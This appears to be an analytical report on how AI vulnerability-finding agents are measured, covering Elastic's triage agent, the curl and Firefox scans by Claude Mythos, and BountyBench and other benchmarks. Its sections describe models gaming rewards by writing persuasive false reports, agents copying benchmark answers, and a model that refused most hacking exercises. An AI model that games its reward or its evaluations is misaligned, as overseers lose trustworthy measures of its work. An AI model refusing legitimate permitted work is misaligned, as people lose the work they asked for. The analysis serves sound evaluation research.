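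Whether 85% is impressive depends on how many of the reports were valid. If humans had rejected 80% of them, a program that rejected everything would score 80%. Elastic doesn't give the proportion for the 764 reports, but its figures for an earlier sample of 300 allow an estimate. Over five rounds of corrections, the agent's accuracy on that sample rose from 75% to 84%. Its precision, the share of the reports it passed that humans had also accepted, rose from 52% to 68%. If both measures treat each report as either accepted or not, these four figures are possible only if humans had accepted about 25% to 28% of the sample. The table shows an example with 78 accepted reports.

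| | First version | After five rounds | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports passed | 39 of 78 | 57 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| Other reports passed | 36 of 222 | 27 of 222 | 0 of 222 |
| Agreement with humans | 75% | 84% | 74% |
| Precision | 52% | 68% | None passed |

The first version agreed with the humans barely more often than a rule of rejecting every report would have. The improved version would still have dismissed 21 of the 78 valid reports, or 27%. The exact share depends on rounding, but no sample that fits the figures puts it much below one in eight. On these numbers, Elastic would miss real flaws if it let the agent close reports alone, and it says it isn't comfortable doing so.

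The agent is much more useful for deciding which reports to read first. In the example, 68% of the reports it passed were valid, compared with 26% of the whole sample. An engineer who read those first would find real flaws more than twice as fast.

The agent may also score lower than 85% on new reports. Elastic had adjusted its rules using its full history of over 3,300 reports, and it doesn't say that it kept the 764 separate. In daily use, HackerOne's AI has already removed many of the easy rejections, so the remaining reports are probably harder. Elastic plans to publish results for new reports once it has enough.

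Agreement with human triagers is also a limited standard, because they make mistakes. An agent that matched Zendesk's staff perfectly would have rejected Daniel's report twice. When the agent and the engineer disagree, the agent may sometimes be right. A better test would have independent experts review those cases without knowing which judgment was the agent's.

The main risk for bounty records is that the verdict becomes less independent. The engineer now reads the agent's analysis along with the report, and may be inclined to agree with it. The agent runs on Claude, as did the hackbot that Thacker and JD built. If a finder and a triager use the same model, both may accept the same wrong argument, leaving only the reproduction step and the engineer's review to catch the error.

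### Triage verdicts as training data

A company that builds a hackbot can use verdicts on the bot's reports to improve it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. An accepted report could earn a reward of 1 and a rejected one a reward of 0. XBOW said it collected traces (step-by-step records of its agent's work) on HackerOne to reinforce its models.

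In the statement that announced its penalties, Bugcrowd says it linked a number of offending accounts to security organizations that appear to be using its triage service as training input. It says these organizations repeatedly sent reports with little detail from several false accounts, "feeding our triage outcomes as reinforcement learning signals", which violates its terms of service. Bugcrowd names no company and doesn't explain how it knows what the verdicts were used for. A platform can observe links between accounts, but the purpose is harder to establish, since a firm that simply hoped to collect bounties by sending many low-effort reports would have behaved in much the same way.

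A builder would want these verdicts because they show whether a company objects to what the agent did, which a coded check can't show. But they have serious drawbacks as training data.

Bug bounty programs are slow to judge reports. A browser test for XSS takes seconds, whereas security leaders told HackerOne that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average, and a program's final decision can take weeks.

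Getting verdicts on reports also takes a lot of work, which someone else has to do. At 45 minutes each, 100,000 verdicts would take 75,000 hours, or roughly 40 people working for a year. That is more than twice as many reports as all of HackerOne received in its record month.

A single operator gets few verdicts, and each carries little information. A yes-or-no answer carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where p is the chance of a yes. This is at most one bit, and at an acceptance rate of 5% it is only 0.29. XBOW's 886 decided reports therefore gave it at most 886 bits, about as much as 110 characters of plain text. Reviewers' comments can add a good deal, but the verdict alone doesn't show which of the model's hundreds of steps went wrong. A rejection may not even mean that a step went wrong, because programs also reject duplicate and out-of-scope reports.

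The most serious drawback for the measure is that a model can increase its reward by writing more persuasively. Suppose it submits 100 reports, 20 of them about real flaws, and triagers accept 90% of the real ones and 5% of the 80 false ones. The model gets 18 + 4 = 22 acceptances. If it learns to write so convincingly that triagers accept 20% of the false ones, it gets 18 + 16 = 34. Its reward has risen by more than half although it hasn't found any more flaws, and nearly half of its accepted reports are now wrong.

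Triagers do seem open to such influence. Elastic considers a report's framing the largest source of wrong verdicts, whether by people or AI. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of its agent repeated the finder's language without checking it. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), open-source maintainers complain that AI-written reports are wordy and exaggerate the consequences of bugs. Stenberg says the same of those sent to curl. This doesn't prove that anyone trained a model to persuade triagers, because language models tend to write at length anyway. Programs can protect themselves by requiring a working demonstration, as Mozilla and Google now do.

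Automatic triage makes verdicts a more practical training signal. HackerOne's AI can respond within 15 minutes at almost no cost, so an operator with enough accounts could send it many versions of a report and learn which ones get through. Identity checks and limits on submissions make this harder. If a triage agent learns from past reports, finders could also shift its standards by sending it misleading ones. Partly for this reason, Elastic's agent doesn't yet learn from outcomes. Splunk, which makes software for analyzing computer logs, updates its triage tool only with lessons that a person has reviewed.

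False accounts also distort the public record. A company could use ten of them to learn what a platform accepts, then open an eleventh for the trained agent and publish only that account's acceptance rate. Outsiders could not connect the failures on the other ten accounts to the company. Bugcrowd's identity checks make this harder but don't prevent it, since a company could register each account with a different employee's ID.

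## Comparing bounty results with maintainers' confirmations and benchmarks

Anyone who doubts a hackbot's bounty record can look at two other kinds of evidence. AI agents also search for flaws in open-source software outside paid programs, and the software's maintainers confirm or reject the agents' findings. Researchers also test agents on benchmarks, whose makers already know where the flaws are.

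| | Bounty verdicts | Maintainers' confirmations | Benchmarks with known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Triagers and the company that pays | The people who have to fix the flaw | Usually software that follows the makers' rules |
| Does anyone know the answer beforehand? | No | No | Yes |
| Can anyone count missed flaws? | No | Roughly, if others find them later | Yes, among the known ones |
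| Main cost | Review time and bounties | Experts' time, often unpaid | Up to tens of hours to build a task, then often a few dollars per run |
| Easiest way to inflate the result | Choose lenient programs and discard weak findings | Publicize the best project, or count every bug as a vulnerability | Memorize or look up the answers |
| Question it suits best | Will companies accept and pay for the work? | How many unknown flaws can agents find in real code? | Which of two agents misses fewer flaws? |

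If Larkfield wanted to buy an agent to scan its own code, it should start with benchmarks, because it would need to know what each candidate misses. The experience of curl and Firefox would be a better guide to how much work the findings would make for its developers.

### Five findings in curl, one vulnerability

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding flaws to release publicly. The Linux Foundation offered the curl project access, but the project never received it. Instead, someone who already had access to the model scanned curl and sent Stenberg the report on May 6.

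Mythos analyzed 178,000 lines of curl's code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the curl security team spent several hours on the five and agreed with only one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. Mythos's report also described about twenty bugs not listed as vulnerabilities, and almost none of those were wrong.

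In the report, "confirmed" meant only that the model had looked at the code again. According to the note on methods, several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate against the source code. The note doesn't mention running an attack.

One in five of the claimed vulnerabilities was real, or about one in 25 findings if ordinary bugs are included. That is a normal yield for curl. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026 describes a week-long review by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI, that also produced one confirmed vulnerability, along with 22 issues.

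Mythos's scan of curl seems to have missed a lot. By June 12, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and Mythos had found one of them. Most flaws reported in curl are years old, so many of the other 17 were probably in the code Mythos scanned. But those 17 came from many finders using many tools, and Mythos scanned the code only once.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. But those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and he acknowledges that these fixes removed many of the easier bugs. He also considers AI tools in general significantly better than older code analyzers.

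Maintainers' verdicts are reliable, but they take work to produce. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost all of his days on security reports, which were arriving at more than one a day. Even correct findings do not always justify this work. Nearly all the findings from Anthropic's later scanning service identified a real problem, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and suggested that curl might reconsider taking part.

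### 271 bugs in Firefox

Two weeks before the curl scan, Mozilla announced fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in Firefox. Mozilla said in the announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes running many copies of the agent at once, each looking for bugs in one file. The agent had to build a test case that reproduced the bug, so Mozilla could dismiss speculative bugs that nobody could reproduce. Mozilla's staff then removed duplicates, rated the bugs and fixed them.

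Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A bug typically counts as high if ordinary browsing can trigger it and AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks how a program uses memory, reports a dangerous error. Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit such a bug with enough effort, and fixes it, generally without building a working attack to check.

Mozilla both found and judged these bugs, so its confirmation isn't independent, as a bounty program's would be. But more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla had little reason to have them work on false alarms. The 271 bugs are strong evidence that Mythos can find real bugs in a heavily tested program, but weaker evidence of how many an attacker could use. Mozilla notes that a single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser isolates the code that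 handles web pages. Some of the test cases assume the attacker has already broken into that isolated part.

Crashes can far outnumber usable attacks. Antiproof, the system built by Shakevsky and colleagues, started from 17,574 suspected flaws and triggered a detectable failure for 1,212 of them, but demonstrated only 510 attacks. In the operating system OpenBSD, 190 failures led to 65 attacks, while in FreeBSD, a related system, 180 led to only 3. Counting failures in FreeBSD would therefore give 60 times as many flaws as counting attacks. However, a failed attempt to demonstrate an attack doesn't prove that none exists, which is a good reason for Mozilla not to wait for a demonstrated attack.

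It would be a mistake to read the figures for curl and Firefox as one success and one failure by the same model:

- Mozilla's agent ran test cases in a search pipeline that engineers had tuned for Firefox. The curl scan was a single review that relied on reading.
- curl's team asked whether each finding was a vulnerability in curl as people are supposed to use it. Mozilla accepted certain memory errors as sufficient.
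- Other AI tools had already gone through curl for most of a year. Mozilla had fixed 22 bugs from its earlier search with Opus 4.6.
- curl publishes a separate CVE catalog entry for each vulnerability. Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find, and Firefox 150 had three such entries covering 316 bugs, some of which Mythos had nothing to do with.

Counted by catalog entries, then, the score would be about three to one instead of 271 to one.

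### Why source code changes the mix of flaws

Memory errors account for much of what Mythos found in Firefox, but they hardly appear in the hackbot records from bounty programs. The main reason is that a memory error often crashes a program, and a tool can detect a crash without knowing what the program is for.

A tester who has the source code can rebuild the program with AddressSanitizer and run it on as many inputs as the budget allows. If the program touches memory it shouldn't, AddressSanitizer stops it and reports where the error occurred, so an agent gets clear feedback after every attempt.

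A tester can't rebuild Larkfield's live shop. If a request crashes something there, the tester may see only an error page, which could have many other causes. Crashing a company's server on purpose also usually breaks the bounty program's rules. Websites also have fewer memory errors to find, because most run on programming languages that manage memory automatically.

Access to source code therefore has less effect on the kinds of flaws found than it first appears. WordPress plugins are open source, yet the reports Wordfence received in August 2025 were largely about web flaws such as XSS and SQL injection, because those are the kinds of flaws such software has. An agent with source code finds memory errors mainly when the program is written in a language like C or C++.

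Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *MobileCybench*. They gave five AI agents 13 Android apps and wrote 495 hidden checks. General checks, such as those for crashes or leaks of a planted secret, applied to every app. The other checks each covered a rule specific to one app. For example, Home Assistant can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. One agent found that any app on the phone could change it.

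In all 124 successful runs, the agents broke an app-specific rule. The general checks ran in only 80 of those runs and never triggered. An evaluation that relied on crashes and planted secrets would have recorded no successes in those 80 runs.

Access to source code raised the agents' success rate only modestly. They broke a rule in 36 of 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack (28.8%) with just the packaged app, and in 41 (32.8%) when they also had the source code. But the number of different flaws they found rose from 12 to 17, and seven flaws turned up only in runs with source code.

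With source code, a tester can also turn other flaws into crashes. Shakevsky and colleagues insert assertions, lines of code that stop the program if it breaks a stated rule, for example by showing one user's file to another. A person or a model still has to state the rule. Antiproof can't yet check XSS, the type of flaw that hackbots reported most in 2025, so a bounty program could learn almost nothing about XSS from an excellent Antiproof record.

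### BountyBench: past bounties as an exam

*BountyBench* (2025) connects benchmarks with bounties. Its makers rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which bounty programs had paid between $10 and $30,485. An agent can face three tasks:

- **Detect:** The agent gets the system and has to find a flaw and submit a working attack. The attack counts if it works on the flawed version and fails once the makers install the repair for a known flaw.
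- **Exploit:** The agent gets the original bounty report and has to produce a working attack.
- **Patch:** The agent has to repair the flaw, so that the makers' own attack fails while the system still passes its ordinary tests.

The makers can adjust a task's difficulty by giving the agent no hint, the type of flaw, or the type plus the title of the bounty report. One task used a flaw in Lunary, a tool for chatbot developers, that let a user from one organization delete another organization's projects. An agent given the type and the title solved it. The agent logged in as two users, deleted one user's project from the other's account and checked that the project was gone.

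In the first results, from 2025, agents had up to three attempts per task and were much better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

| Agent | Detect | Bounties for detected flaws | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | $3,720 | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5% | $2,400 | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 5% | $1,350 | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | $1,025 | 67.5% | 60% |

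The dollar scores add up the bounties that finders originally received. They distinguish agents with equal percentages, but not very reliably. A score of 5% is two flaws out of 40, so the gap between $2,400 and $1,025 depends on which two flaws each agent happened to find. The largest bounty, $30,485, also makes up about half of the benchmark's total, which Shakevsky and colleagues put at over $60,000. The agents that repaired 90% of the flaws earned at most $14,422, less than a quarter of the money, so they can't have repaired that one.

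Memorization probably didn't inflate these results much, since flaws made public after the models' training data ended accounted for $7,920 of the $9,700 total that the agents detected. Telling agents the type of flaw had a larger effect, raising the combined value of their detections to $18,705.

BountyBench can measure recall, which a bounty record can't. But an agent that found a real flaw the benchmark's makers hadn't included would score nothing for it, though a bounty program might have paid for the same work.

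### The BountyBench scores of 2026

| Published | Agent | Known flaws detected | What counted as a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | A working attack |
| February 2026 | Co-RedTeam, Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | BountyBench's own evaluation |
| July 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 27 of 46 (59%) | A finding that matches the known report |
| July 2026 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31 of 46 (67%) | A finding that matches the known report |
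| July 2026 | Antiproof, GPT-5.5 | 44 of 46 (96%) | A finding that matches the known report |

The February score comes from *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google system in which one agent proposes flaws and another criticizes the proposals. The July scores come from Shakevsky and colleagues.

The February and July results come from different tests, so they don't show that detection tripled. In the July test, a finding counted if it had the same meaning as the known report, so an agent could score without a working attack. Shakevsky and colleagues also pointed the plain agents at a candidate file, while agents in the original test had to search a whole system. The number of flaws differs too, because they counted CVE entries instead of bounties.

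Antiproof's 96% calls for further caution. Antiproof uses search rules that models wrote and refined on known vulnerabilities, rather than just asking a model to look for flaws. Its makers had also studied more than 400 reports from the projects in the test, so the rules may fit those projects unusually well. The rules flagged 32,705 places in the 66 systems of the full test. Later checks narrow these down, but the 96% counts only the flaws Antiproof found, with no deduction for false alarms.

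The full test included 20 flaws that attackers had exploited and that became public in 2025 or 2026, partly to make memorization less likely. Claude Code found 8 of these (40%), compared with 67% of the BountyBench flaws. It may have memorized some of the older BountyBench flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder. The drop was smaller for Codex with GPT-5.5, from 59% to 50%.

### What else can distort a benchmark score

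Some models refuse hacking tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of a set of hacking exercises at $1.16 per solved exercise. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 90.6% of the attempts, so it must have solved every exercise it didn't refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best agent in MobileCybench, where the researchers saw no refusals from it.

Agents can also look up a benchmark's answers instead of working them out. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks for general tasks such as research and programming. Of 53 hand-labeled runs on a science benchmark, 38 copied the answer from a source and 12 derived it. The researchers may have picked runs that looked suspicious, so this isn't a general rate of cheating. But the vulnerabilities in BountyBench are public, so an agent with web access could look up the original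 reports.

A benchmark is much less useful once most models do well on it. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests how well models find and patch security bugs. On its November 2026 leaderboard, the top model scored 80.36% at $3.66 per test, and another model scored 75.36% at $0.05 per test. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the cheaper model is nearly as capable or the remaining tasks are ones that hardly any model can solve.

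MobileCybench avoids some of these problems because its checks can detect flaws that nobody knew about when the researchers wrote the checks. The work uncovered 23 new flaws, 12 of which maintainers have validated so far, so it is partly a benchmark and partly a source of maintainers' confirmations. Its recall figure is less informative. Agents detected 19 of 24 reference flaws, but the project itself had uncovered 23 of those 24, so the list can't include flaws that neither the researchers nor the agents noticed.

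When the agents had an ordinary user account and no source code, all five succeeded on the same 2 of 12 apps. This result is a reason to be cautious about the high scores elsewhere.

### How fast agents have improved

Bounty hunters, maintainers and benchmark makers all saw large gains between 2025 and late 2026, and several of them noticed a change early in 2026. JD's hackbot improved with the Claude 4.6 models. Mozilla found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, after experiments with older models had produced too many false alarms to be practical. Stenberg dates the wave of good reports to about March. These people were looking for different types of flaw and had different standards, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the change was real.

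They disagree about its size, and much of the disagreement comes from how each source counts.

Firefox shows the steepest rise in security bugs fixed, from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 to 423 in April 2026. But Mozilla credits better methods of running the models as well as better models, so the jump from 22 bugs found with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos doesn't mean that Mythos is twelve times as capable. The counts also depend on how many old bugs are left. Once agents have found most of them, the monthly figure will fall even if the agents keep getting better.

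A bounty acceptance rate can stay flat while agents improve, because better agents also produce more duplicates. Rankings can stay flat too, since they compare finders only with each other. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out that most of XBOW's findings came when o3-mini was the state of the art, and that people were still doing bug bounties several model generations later. This is a fair objection to predictions that companies' agents would take over, but it doesn't show that the agents stopped improving, because many of those people now use agents themselves.

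At Wordfence, the share of reports with declared AI use rose from 16% to about 66% in roughly five months. Wordfence pays the same whether or not finders used AI, so they had little reason to lie about it. The number of reports has grown by 453% since October 2025. If October had 100 reports, 84 of them without declared AI use, there would now be 553, about 188 of them without it. Reports without declared AI use would therefore have more than doubled, so either some finders don't mention using AI or something else also brought in more reports. Wordfence doesn't publish acceptance rates for the two groups, so it's unclear whether AI improved the reports.

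Benchmarks should give the clearest measure of progress because they test systems on the same flaws each time. On BountyBench, the best published detection rate rose from 12.5% to 20% in nine months. The later rise to 96% came from a specialized system judged by an easier standard.

A cleaner comparison would run older and newer models on the same code, with the same budget and the same judge. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) comes close to this for crashes. Of 77 challenges, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a crash in 35, Sonnet 4.6 in 50 and Opus 4.8 in 60. However, Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Opus a large one, so the results don't separate the effect of size from progress between model generations. Effort also affects the results. Opus tended to stop before it had used all its turns, and Sonnet scored better than Opus on the easier challenges.
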